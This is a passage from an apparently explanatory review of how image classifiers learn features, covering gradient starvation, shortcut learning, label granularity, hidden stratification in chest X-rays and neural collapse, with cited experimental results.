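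### How one feature uses up the gradient

Simplicity helps predict which feature a network learns first, but it doesn't explain why the network then fails to learn the others. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) proposed that when one feature quickly makes the network confident about a photo, little cross-entropy gradient remains for the photo's other features. They named this effect gradient starvation.

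Suppose an ear response is 2 for dogs and −2 for cats, and a coat response is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The network multiplies each response by a weight that starts at zero, then adds the products to get m, the "dog" logit minus the "cat" logit. For a dog, each training step raises each weight in proportion to the feature's value times 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to "dog". The ear weight therefore grows twice as fast as the coat weight. Because the ear response is also twice as large, ears always supply four-fifths of m.

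The network reaches 99% confidence when m is 4.6, with 3.68 from the ears and 0.92 from the coat. By then 1 − p has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, so both weights are growing at a fiftieth of their initial speed. If a hat hides the ears in a new photo, only the 0.92 from the coat is left and the confidence drops to 71.5%. If the coat had been the only feature in training, it would have supplied the whole 4.6. The coat is a perfect predictor in both cases, but the network learns to rely on it less when the ears are also present.

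A feature can also be crowded out because it is rare, such as the distinctive marking of an uncommon breed within the broad class "dog". Tachet des Combes and colleagues analysed a small network in which every example of a class has one feature and 10% also have a second, with neither feature present in the other class. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that when the network is 99.99% confident about its training examples, it gives an example with only the rare feature at most a 72% probability of belonging to the class. If half of the examples have the second feature, the limit rises to 99%.

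They then brightened every dog photo in a training set and darkened every cat photo. A standard network trained on these photos correctly classified 100% of new photos altered in the same way, but only 43.2% of unaltered ones. This shows that features such as whiskers had too little effect on the output for the network to classify unaltered photos reliably. The researchers concluded that the network had not learned such features, but it may have computed some that barely affected its output. Retraining only the last layer on unaltered photos would show whether it had.

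Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues extended the theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020) by proving that, in a simplified network with two overlapping features, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. As an illustration, they describe a book of chess positions in which a red arrow marks the best move. A network can get every move in the book right by following the arrows, so training on the book does not require it to learn chess.

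In one experiment, the researchers trained a network to sort coloured handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the shape of the digit could predict at most 75% of them. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7% accuracy on the test, while the same kind of network trained on grey images got 73.0%. Colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so relying on it was not in itself a statistical mistake, but the network failed by making so little use of shape as well.

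If starvation is the cause, keeping the network from becoming too confident should help. Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on the square of the logits, which keeps the gradient from fading as it does in ordinary training. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%. The network with the penalty had learned to use shape as well as colour, since its predictions on blank coloured images followed colour as closely as those of the network without it. The researchers chose the penalty's strength by looking at test performance, so the result is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than for the penalty's value as a practical method.

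The same approach worked on photographs of celebrities. A ResNet-50 trained to tell blond from dark hair was 94.6% accurate overall, but only 40.4% accurate on its worst group, blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training photos. Training with a version of the penalty lowered overall accuracy to 91.6% but raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2%. Pezeshki and colleagues note that starvation can also be useful. If new photos share the dominant feature, a network that ignores weaker features is less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training set.

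### Shortcuts and the neural tangent kernel

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not under changed conditions. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, trace shortcuts to the way training examples cluster. They use the neural tangent kernel, a table that shows, for every pair of training images, how much a small training step on one changes the network's output for the other. If a network responds strongly to water, a step on a photo of a duck on a lake will also change its output for other photos of lakes.

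Such a table can be broken down into independent patterns over the images, called eigenfunctions. One pattern might be positive for photos with water and negative for photos with land. Each has an eigenvalue λ, which sets how fast the network learns it. For a very wide network trained with squared error, the error along a pattern after time t is exp(−ηλt) times its initial size, where η is the learning rate. If the eigenvalue is 10 for the background and 1 for the bird's shape, the shape error is still at 61% of its initial size when the background error has fallen to 0.7%.

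Lim and colleagues prove for linear networks that features shared by large clusters of examples have larger eigenvalues, provided the clusters lie at similar distances from the origin. If 95% of waterbirds appear on water, the network will learn the background early. This explains speed, but a slow feature could still catch up. A second proof shows why it may not. In a simple case where the clusters lie in perpendicular directions, each at distance 1 from the origin, the trained network gives a cluster's direction a weight of

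w = π / (V + π)

where π is the cluster's share of the examples and V is the average spread of examples within clusters. With V = 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09. With V = 0.001 the weights are 1.00 and 0.98, so the imbalance almost disappears.

The role of V may explain an apparent conflict with earlier work. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that how easily a network can pick up a feature may outweigh how well the feature predicts the label, but its theory predicted this bias only for nonlinear networks. Lim and colleagues point out that the theory assumed clusters with very little spread. Their result also shows that even a very strong penalty on logits does not remove the bias. It gives a linear network trained with cross-entropy the same decision boundary as one trained with squared error, and that boundary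 still favours the larger clusters.

The theory covers linear networks, but the researchers also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which 95% of the training images pair waterbirds with water and landbirds with land. On test images with random pairings, the network's answers matched a shortcut label more often than the true label. The shortcut label also aligned more closely with the top eigenfunctions. This alignment is more informative than the match with the network's answers, which was expected because the researchers chose the shortcut label by inspecting those answers.

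A network's reliance on a shortcut can fade during training. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, followed a network as it trained on coloured digits. It learned colour quickly, but later came to rely mainly on the digit's shape. Adding noise to the images strengthened the reliance on colour, while smaller training batches weakened it. Hermann and Lampinen saw a similar reversal with their strings of digits. When the easy feature matched the label only 65% of the time, the network learned it first, then relied on it less as it learned the hard one. An imperfect shortcut gets some training examples wrong, and these keep supplying a gradient that can build a better feature. But the network may also just memorise those examples, as the experiments of Shah and colleagues show.

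### What a single training run leaves out

If a network learns only enough features to classify its training photographs, another network trained on the same photographs might learn different ones. Zhang and Bottou (2023), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, use this idea to measure what a single training run misses. They join the penultimate representations of two networks and train a linear classifier on the result. If this classifier has a lower loss than one trained on the second network's representation alone, the first network's representation contains useful information that the second's lacks.

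Two networks that both reach the lowest possible loss provably gain nothing from being joined, as long as the task and the kind of photos stay the same. The proof doesn't cover new tasks. One network might recognise a bird by its beak and another by its feet, with equal success on the original classes. They would not do equally well on a new class that differs from the others only in its feet.

Zhang and Bottou trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the photos. They tested the joined representations on ImageNet, then trained linear probes for iNaturalist, which contains photos of plants and animals, and CIFAR-100, which contains tiny photos in 100 classes. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

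| Network | Weights (millions) | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 75.6 | 37.9 | 73.2 |
| One ResNet-50, four times as wide | 375 | 78.5 | 38.7 | 74.8 |
| Four joined before training | 94 | 75.6 | 41.9 | 74.1 |
| Four joined after training | 94 | 78.2 | 46.6 | 78.2 |
| Ten joined after training | 235 | 78.4 | 49.7 | 79.6 |

Joining ten networks added less than 3 points on ImageNet but almost 12 on iNaturalist. Size does not explain the larger gain, because the wide network has four times as many weights as the four joined networks and a representation of the same length, yet it gained less than a point on iNaturalist. Each ordinary network had therefore missed features that other runs found, and this was hard to detect using the ImageNet labels.

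The third row shows crowding out within a single training run. The researchers joined four networks before training them as one, using the same architecture as in the fourth row. One of the four accounted for nearly all of the combined network's performance. The ImageNet accuracies of the separate parts differed by as much as 73 points, presumably because the part that learned fastest left the others with little gradient.

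The features a network learns depend partly on chance. On images of tumours from a hospital that supplied no training data, normally trained networks averaged 66.6% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points between runs. Starting training from twenty joined networks raised the average to 76.5% and reduced the standard deviation to 0.5 points.

Weight decay can make a network discard even more features. A feature that duplicates what others already provide does not reduce the training loss, so weight decay shrinks its weights with nothing to counteract it. Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of tiny photos, with and without slight weight decay. Weight decay raised accuracy from 91.4% to 94.9%, but it lowered the accuracy of a linear probe on CIFAR-100 using the same representations from 49.7% to 29.2%. A developer who chose between the two networks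 by their accuracy on CIFAR-10 would pick the one that transfers far worse. When the networks were trained on CIFAR-100 and probed on CIFAR-10, weight decay lowered accuracy by only 3 points, perhaps because 100 classes leave fewer features redundant.

The network had evidently learned some of the missing features earlier in training, then overwritten them while still training on its original task. The researchers saved five copies of a single network at intervals during a run with large training steps, then joined the copies. On tasks with new classes and only one or five labelled examples per class, the joined copies did about as well as five separately trained networks and much better than the best single copy.

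Joining also helped networks trained without labels, so classification labels can't be the only cause. Zhang and Bottou attribute the problem to optimisation itself, which does not push a network to learn features that don't improve performance on the training task.

### Shortcuts in photographs

In the mid-2010s a programmer ran CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, on a photo of a sofa with a leopard-print cover, and it classified the photo as "jaguar". ImageNet has separate classes for jaguars, leopards and cheetahs. Jaguars have large rings of spots with smaller spots inside, leopards have smaller rings, and cheetahs have plain spots. These patterns stay visible when the animal curls up or turns its back, so they are more dependable than the outline of its body. Few training photos show spotted furniture, so a network that identifies big cats by their spots will rarely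 be wrong in training.

One sofa can't show how much a network depends on spots in general, or whether it also computes the sofa's shape. Waterbirds gives broader evidence about backgrounds. Lim and colleagues mapped the parts of each photo that affected the features a small convolutional network learned fastest. In Waterbirds, these parts were mostly in the background. In the celebrity photos, they were on the edges of the face or in the background, although the task was to identify hair colour. The 95% pairing in Waterbirds was deliberate, but the celebrity photos already contained the link between gender and hair colour.

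### Texture or shape

In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely mainly on texture, while people rely mainly on shape. They used style transfer to combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as the outline of a boat with the surface of a chair. People usually classified these images by shape, and the networks usually classified them by texture. The same year, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge reported that networks limited to small patches of a photo, with no information about how the patches were arranged, also did well on ImageNet.

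The texture result became one of the best-known claims about image classifiers. Hermann and Lampinen cite later work which found that shape could be decoded better than texture from the convolutional layers of a network trained on ImageNet. The networks may therefore have held information about shape that had little effect on their answers.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise the original test. The transferred "texture" often included colours and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so it filled a larger area than the shape. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes of the objects, which may have drawn their attention to shape. A more basic objection is that a forced choice between two conflicting cues doesn't measure how much a network needs either cue in an ordinary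 photo.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of information at a time and measured the drop in accuracy. They cut each photo into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape. A 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shapes such as ears or wheels. They reduced the texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed the colour by converting the photos to grey. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted 800 photos into 16 categories, and the people saw each photo for a fifth of a second. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that people and some of the networks kept.

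| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a modern convolutional network | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

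Disrupting local shape reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy far more than reducing texture did, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. With modern training, the same architecture kept more than twice as much accuracy when local shape was disrupted, so the convolutional design does not make such heavy dependence inevitable.

The comparison between shape and texture is less certain than it looks, because the two treatments were not equally strong. In the researchers' measurements on ImageNet photos, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A filter as strong as the shuffle might have caused a larger drop in accuracy. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, and networks trained with some modern methods could have an advantage because those methods alter photos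 in similar ways. Even with the milder smoothing filter, the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy, compared with 2% for people.

The older and newer results agree more than their titles suggest. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when a 3 by 3 shuffle scrambled the overall shape, which fits the finding that small patches are often enough to classify an image. The remaining dispute is largely about whether to call the information in those patches texture or local shape. A jaguar's ring of spots could count as either. Under either term, this network could often identify an object without its overall shape.

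A network that uses texture may not represent it as people do. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) compared VGG-19, a convolutional classifier, with three vision transformers. They asked 51 people to find the odd one out among three textures, and the transformers' representations predicted the answers better than VGG-19's did. VGG-19 also differed most from the transformers on simple artificial textures and least on photographs of objects. The study did not test texture against shape. It also doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because only VGG-19 had been trained to assign labels from a fixed class set, and at least two of the transformers, CLIP and DINO-v2, had learned from much larger collections than ImageNet.

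The cue that matters most also depends on the images and the classes. Burgert and colleagues repeated the tests with ResNet-50 networks trained from random weights on medical images and on aerial and satellite photos. Removing colour greatly reduced performance on most of the medical collections. Reducing texture hurt performance much more on the aerial and satellite photos than on everyday photos, probably because classes such as fields and residential areas differ mainly in their surface patterns.

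## How the choice of classes decides which differences are learned

The most direct test of whether labels decide what a network learns is to keep the photos the same and change only the labels. A photo of a whippet, for example, could have the label "animal", "dog" or "whippet". Label granularity is how finely a set of classes divides the images, so a set with 120 dog breeds has finer granularity than a set with the single class "dog".

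Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, show exactly what a finer label adds to the loss. If a network gives a probability to every breed, its probability for "dog" is the sum over all the dog breeds. The cross-entropy for a photo of a whippet then splits into two parts:

−log p(whippet) = −log p(dog) − log [p(whippet) / p(dog)]

The first part is the loss for the coarse label "dog", and the second penalises confusing the whippet with other dogs. Suppose the network gives 30% to "whippet", 60% to "greyhound" and 10% to various cats. The first part is then 0.105 and the second 1.099, which total 1.204. The gradient on the correct logit is only −0.1 with the label "dog", because the network already gives dogs 90%, but it is −0.7 with the label "whippet", where most of the loss comes from confusing whippets with greyhounds.

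### Common features and rare ones

In *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023), Hong, Cui and colleagues developed a theory of which features a network learns from coarse and fine labels. They revised it in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024). Pretraining is training a network before reusing it for another task.

The theory treats an image as a set of patches, each described by d numbers. A feature v is a fixed direction in this d-dimensional space. A patch that contains the feature is

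x = αv + ζ

where α is close to 1 and ζ is weak random noise. The other patches contain only noise. There are two superclasses, such as cats and dogs, and each has k subclasses, such as breeds. All cats share one common feature, which could be the shape of their ears, and each breed also has a feature of its own, such as a type of fur.

An easy sample has several patches with the common feature and about as many with the breed's feature. In a hard sample, noise replaces the common feature. The image also has faint traces of the other superclass's common feature and one patch of strong noise, which can mislead the network. A close-up of a Persian cat's fur is a hard sample because the ears are out of the frame. The fur is still enough to identify the breed and therefore the species.

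The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron compares its weights with every patch, and a class's score is the sum of its neurons' responses. Before training, the random weights happen to make a few neurons sensitive to each feature, with about as many for the rare features as for the common ones.

Training on the labels "cat" and "dog" strengthens the detectors for different features at different speeds. Every cat photo shows the ears, but only one in k shows Persian fur, so the ear detectors grow about k times as fast. When gradient starvation begins, the response to Persian fur is about k times weaker than the response to the ears. Tachet des Combes and colleagues described a similar effect for rare features, but here the labels determine which features are rare. If the labels name breeds, every photo in the class "Persian" shows both the ears and the fur, so the detectors for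 both grow at about the same speed.

Hong and colleagues prove that, for large d, the error of a network trained with coarse labels falls towards zero on easy samples but stays above a fixed level on hard samples for any practical length of training. They also prove that with fine labels, the error falls towards zero on both kinds of sample. Both networks are tested on telling cats from dogs, and the prediction of the network trained on breeds is the species of its highest-scoring breed.

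Suppose there are 50 breeds of each species, and that training on "cat" and "dog" raises the response to cat ears to 5. The response to Persian fur is then about 5/50 = 0.1. In the close-up, the fur adds 0.1 to the score for "cat". If a shadow that looks slightly like a dog's ear adds 0.3 to the score for "dog", the network classifies the image as "dog" with 55% confidence. If training on breeds had made the responses to the ears and the fur 2.5 each, the fur would add 2.5 to the score for "cat", which would outweigh the 0.3 from the shadow.

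The proof rests on strong assumptions:

- All features are equally strong and perpendicular to each other, and each superclass and subclass has a single feature of its own.
- The labels contain no errors and match the features exactly.
- The subclasses are equally common, and their number k is neither very small nor larger than d^0.4.
- Each class has its own hidden neurons, whose output weights stay fixed at 1.
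- The network trains only on easy samples.

The last assumption has the most influence on the size of the effect. A real collection of cat photos includes some close-ups of fur, and the network can learn about fur from its errors on these even when the label is only "cat". Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their setting exaggerates the bias, but argue that a network may still memorise the few hard photos before it learns the rare features. The assumption of perpendicular features also rules out overlap between the two levels, whereas in real photos the features that separate cats from dogs may also help to separate breeds.

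### Changing the labels of ImageNet and iNaturalist

To test the effect on photographs, Hong and colleagues pretrained vision transformers on ImageNet-21k, a version of the full ImageNet database with 12.7 million training images in 21,843 classes. They made the labels coarser by replacing each class with one of its ancestors in the WordNet hierarchy but left the images unchanged. They then reused each network for the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes, either by fine-tuning or with a linear probe. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

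| Classes in pretraining | Fine-tuning | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.51 | 81.45 |
| 5,995 | 81.28 | 78.33 |
| 2,281 | 80.26 | 75.66 |
| 519 | 77.53 | 68.95 |
| 160 | 75.53 | 63.65 |
| 38 | 72.75 | 57.35 |

A network trained only on the 1,000 classes reached 77.91%. Pretraining on ten times as many images therefore didn't help when the labels had only 519 classes. The choice of labels lowered the probe's accuracy by up to 24 points, but fine-tuning reduced this loss to 10, presumably because it let the network learn some of the missing features. The coarse labels had not erased the finer distinctions, since the probe on the 38-class network was still right 57% of the time, when guessing would give 0.1%.

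*On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) points out that the ImageNet hierarchy does not measure granularity consistently, because its final classes lie at many different depths. Moving up one level may merge a few similar breeds in one branch and very different objects in another. Hong and colleagues also pretrained only one network per level.

The lower rows of the table go beyond what the theory covers, since the network has to learn more classes after pretraining than it had during it. A second test on the same images, deciding whether a photo shows a living thing, is closer to the theory. After fine-tuning, a network pretrained on just these two classes had an error of 7.90%, and one pretrained on all 21,843 had 6.56%. With a linear probe instead of fine-tuning, the network pretrained on all 21,843 was less accurate, at 87.5% compared with 91.7%. It had evidently learned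 useful features, but not in a form that let a single weighted sum separate living things from everything else.

The clearest evidence on which labels help comes from iNaturalist 2021, where the hierarchy follows the biology of the plants and animals. Hong and colleagues used 500,000 photos, and the final task was to classify photos into 11 broad groups. A ResNet-34 pretrained on those 11 groups had an error of 5.25%. The error fell to 4.83% with 273 classes and 4.79% with 1,103, then rose slightly to 4.84% with 6,485. Pretraining on 1,103 classes therefore removed about one error in eleven. The theory predicts a small gain if most photos are easy, but the experiment did not check whether the corrected photos were the hard ones.

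Finer labels helped only under two conditions. The hierarchy had to be meaningful, with photos in the same class sharing something visible. Random class numbers raised the error to between 6.1% and 6.6%. The fine labels also had to align with the final task. The researchers tested this by automatically clustering photos by their CLIP representations. When they clustered the photos within each of the 11 groups separately, the error was between 5.14% and 5.37%. When they ignored the 11 groups, so that one cluster could mix birds with mammals, it was between 5.42% and 5.60%, which is worse than using no finer labels.

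Each class also needs enough photos. Splitting the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 2,000 to 8,000 clusters brought no improvement, which Hong and colleagues attribute to the small number of photos left in each cluster.

### When finer labels make the answer worse

Learning more differences does not always improve accuracy on the coarse task. Pirovano and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10 photos of cats, dogs, cars and trucks, and grouped these four classes into two coarse ones in different ways. Training on the four fine labels never gave better results than training on the two coarse ones when the task was to separate cats and dogs from cars and trucks, but it consistently did when the task was to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars.

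This happens because each task requires the network to learn different distinctions. It can solve the first task by detecting wheels or paws, so it doesn't need to tell a cat from a dog. The second task does require telling cats from dogs, as does training on the fine labels, which put them in separate classes. Although the first grouping is more natural, it requires the network to learn the least about the animals.

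The amount of data also mattered. On several collections of small images, fine labels helped when there were few images relative to the size of the network, but coarse labels were better when there were many. With many images, the networks trained on fine labels began to make more mistakes even on their training data, which suggests that they lacked the capacity to learn both the fine and the coarse distinctions. The larger AlexNet did not always follow this pattern, so the result may not apply to large modern classifiers.

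Learning coarse labels can also interfere with learning fine ones in the same network. *Your "Flamingo" is My "Bird"* (2020) trained a network to predict both at once. Giving more weight to the fine labels improved the coarse predictions, but giving more weight to the coarse labels made the fine predictions steadily worse. Coarse labels do less harm when the network isn't also being trained on fine ones. Eleven broad ImageNet classes are too few on their own to separate the 1,000 original classes, but *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) added them to a self-supervised method and raised its nearest-neighbour score, Recall@1, on the original classes from 42.8% to 51.4%.

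### Fine distinctions from coarse labels

An older experiment seems to contradict the theory. Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, used WordNet to merge the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 127 and trained one AlexNet on each set of labels, using the same 1.2 million images. They then fine-tuned both networks to detect objects in PASCAL images and classify scenes in SUN images. The table gives mean average precision (a detection score out of 100) for PASCAL and percent accuracy for SUN.

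| Pretraining | PASCAL | SUN |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 classes | 58.3 | 52.2 |
| 127 classes | 55.5 | 48.7 |
| None (random weights) | 41.3 | 35.7 |

On both tasks, the 127 classes gave about four-fifths of the benefit of pretraining. Huh and colleagues also tested whether the network could tell apart original classes it had not been trained to separate, by giving each photo the class of its nearest neighbour in the network's representation. Accuracy was only about 15% lower than for a network trained on those classes directly. For example, a network trained to recognise monkeys in general could often match one macaque with another.

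Part of the explanation is that 127 classes are not very coarse. In the theory, the response to a subclass feature is weaker by a factor of k, the number of subclasses in each class. Of the 127 classes, 65 were original ImageNet classes, and the other 62 combined the remaining 935 original classes, about 15 each. The coarsest labels in the ImageNet-21k experiment each combined about 575 classes on average.

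A network that has to separate 127 kinds of object also needs many features, and some of these will differ between breeds. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) supports this with an experiment that merged the classes of CIFAR-100 into 5, 10, 15 or 20 groups. Training on the fine labels made the network more accurate at classifying images into these groups, but the gain shrank as the number of groups grew and was negligible beyond 15.

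The results also measure different things. The theorem concerns a network's own predictions on photos that lack the common feature, while Huh and colleagues averaged over ordinary photos. If a network's response to fur is 50 times weaker than its response to ears, fur has little effect on the prediction "cat", but the theorem doesn't rule out that a new classifier could give that response more weight. In the transfer tasks, fine-tuning could also add features that pretraining had missed.

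The measured losses are fairly similar. In the ImageNet-21k experiment, the linear probe's accuracy was 15% lower with 519 classes than with all 21,843, and 22% lower with 160. *On the effectiveness of task granularity for transfer learning* (2018) reports a comparable loss for videos of human actions. A linear classifier identified the fine actions with 41.7% accuracy from a network trained on broad groups of actions, compared with 50.4% from a network trained on the fine actions. The agreement is only rough because these comparisons use different networks, images and tests, but they all indicate that moderately coarse labels weaken the finer distinctions and leave most of them readable.

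Huh and colleagues tested only AlexNet, and they cautioned that PASCAL and SUN may be too similar to ImageNet to reveal what a network lacks.

### Eight classes and human judgments of similarity

Much coarser labels can produce representations closer to human perception. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained hundreds of networks on ImageNet photos sorted into between 2 and 64 classes. To create the classes, they found the directions in which the photos varied most in the representations of a pretrained network such as CLIP. They then split the photos at the median along each direction, so three directions gave 2³ = 8 classes.

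The researchers then compared the networks with people. In 4.7 million trials covering 1,854 kinds of object, more than 12,000 participants had picked the odd one out of three pictures. The researchers ranked all pairs of objects by how different people found them and by how different a network's representations of them were, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. For 82% of the objects, a network trained on eight classes agreed with people better than the same network trained on 1,000. It also did better than every large pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP. In a separate comparison with brain recordings from people and macaques, training on eight classes was enough to match or exceed the result for 1,000.

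CLIP's own knowledge could have entered through the labels, so Mehta and Bonner also defined eight classes by hand, according to whether an object is natural or artificial, small or large, and indoors or outdoors. Training on these eight classes did as well as training on 1,000 classes when compared with the human brain recordings, and better when compared with the similarity judgments. A network trained on classes based on raw pixel values, which mostly reflect brightness and contrast, agreed less with the brain's higher visual areas than an untrained network did, so the kind of distinction matters more than the number of classes.

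Training on broad classes pushes apart groups that people also see as very different, such as animals, food and vehicles. A network can therefore score well on this measure and still confuse a whippet with a greyhound, so the result doesn't mean that eight classes teach a network more about objects. Mehta and Bonner say that recognising fine categories requires learning more than a handful of broad distinctions.

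### Hidden subclasses in chest X-rays

In medicine, a coarse label can hide a difference that matters to the patient. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for cases where a class contains distinct, unlabelled subclasses and the classifier does badly on some of them.

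Their main example is pneumothorax, in which air around a lung makes it collapse. Doctors usually treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. The researchers examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 conditions. The label "pneumothorax" covers both treated and untreated patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and found that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no drain.

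The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test images, and the team compared the network's AUC on cases with and without a drain. AUC is the probability that the network scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.87 for all pneumothorax cases, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients already being treated. The network was weakest on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

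The drain acts much like the common feature in the theory of Hong and colleagues, and an untreated case is like a hard sample. But unlike a cat's ears, which are part of the cat, the drain is a shortcut that gives no information about what a collapsed lung looks like.

The network did represent the difference between pneumothorax images with and without a drain, although the labels did not record it. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues automatically grouped the pneumothorax images by the network's final features, 84% of the images in a group with few errors had a drain, compared with 17% in a group with many errors. The same method failed to separate known subclasses in a collection of bone X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), such searches have a general weakness because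 training makes networks insensitive to variation that is irrelevant to the labels. Grouping a network's representations will not reveal a difference that the network no longer responds to.

The problem extends beyond X-rays. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, warns that models trained on labels such as "cancer present" or "cancer absent" can systematically miss rare or aggressive variants even when their overall scores are high. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that clinically important subgroups often don't match the patient information available to developers.

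A system with a much larger set of labels did better on pneumothorax. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial network that detects up to 124 findings on chest X-rays, and compared its performance across subgroups, including patients with a drain. The network had an AUC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and did not do significantly worse in any subgroup. This fits the idea that finer labels protect against poor performance on hidden subclasses, but the study did not retrain the same network with fewer labels, so better training images or more careful labelling could also explain the result.

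## How images of one class become nearly identical inside the network

Grouping a network's representations can reveal hidden subclasses, such as X-rays with and without a chest drain, only if the network still represents images of the same class differently. Training tends to shrink these differences, especially in the last layers. In the extreme case, every training photo of a dog has the same representation in the second-to-last layer, and a new final layer could learn from it only that the photo shows a dog. Researchers disagree about how close ordinary classifiers come to this state and whether it helps or hurts when someone reuses the network for new classes.

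### The four properties of neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, gave this state its name. They trained three convolutional designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image collections, ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet. Training ran for 300 or 350 epochs and continued after the networks classified almost all their training images correctly. In this last phase the training accuracy has almost no room to rise, but the cross-entropy keeps falling as the network becomes more confident. The last two layers meanwhile approached four properties:

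- NC1: All training images of a class have the same penultimate representation, which is the class mean.
- NC2: The class means are equally far from their common centre, and every pair of them forms the same angle, the widest that is possible for all pairs at once.
- NC3: The final layer's weights for a class point in the same direction as the class mean.
- NC4: The network assigns an image to the class whose mean is nearest.

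Papyan and colleagues proved that NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2 if the final layer is the best linear classifier for the representations it receives.

NC1 compares two kinds of variation. Let h be the representation of an image, μ_c the mean of its class and μ_G the mean over all classes. The total variation splits exactly into two parts:

Σ_T = Σ_W + Σ_B

Σ_W is the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all images, and Σ_B is the average of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ over the classes. If a single number described each image, with dogs at 9 and 11 and cats at −9 and −11, the variation within classes would be 1 and the variation between them would be 100. Under NC1, the variation within classes shrinks towards zero relative to the variation between them, until only the differences between class means remain.

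NC2 is easiest to picture with three classes, such as "dog", "wolf" and "teapot". Measured from their common centre, the means lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart:

| Class | Mean |
|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) |
| Wolf | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Teapot | (−0.5, −0.87) |

The cosine of the angle between "dog" and "wolf" is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. Four classes form a regular tetrahedron, and the general shape is a regular simplex. For K classes the cosine is

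cos θ = −1 / (K − 1)

This follows because the class means average to zero. If K vectors of length 1 add up to zero and every pair is separated by the same angle θ, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1) cos θ = 0, so cos θ = −1/(K − 1). With 1,000 classes the cosine is about −0.001, so any two class means are almost at right angles.

In the example, "dog" is the same distance, 1.73, from "wolf" as from "teapot". A collapsed network's representations therefore don't reflect that dogs look more like wolves than like teapots. The labels already make all classes equally different from one another. Nassar, Hayat and colleagues (2022) point out in *LAVA* that standard training encourages a network to treat "bus" and "school bus" as two unrelated classes.

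At full collapse, a training photo's representation is one of K points, one for each class, so it carries no more information than the label. Two photos of dogs no longer differ even in the directions that don't affect the output. The penultimate layer would then contain no information about a dog's coat or posture, whereas an uncollapsed network might still contain that information there without using it.

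### Why training favours collapse but rarely completes it

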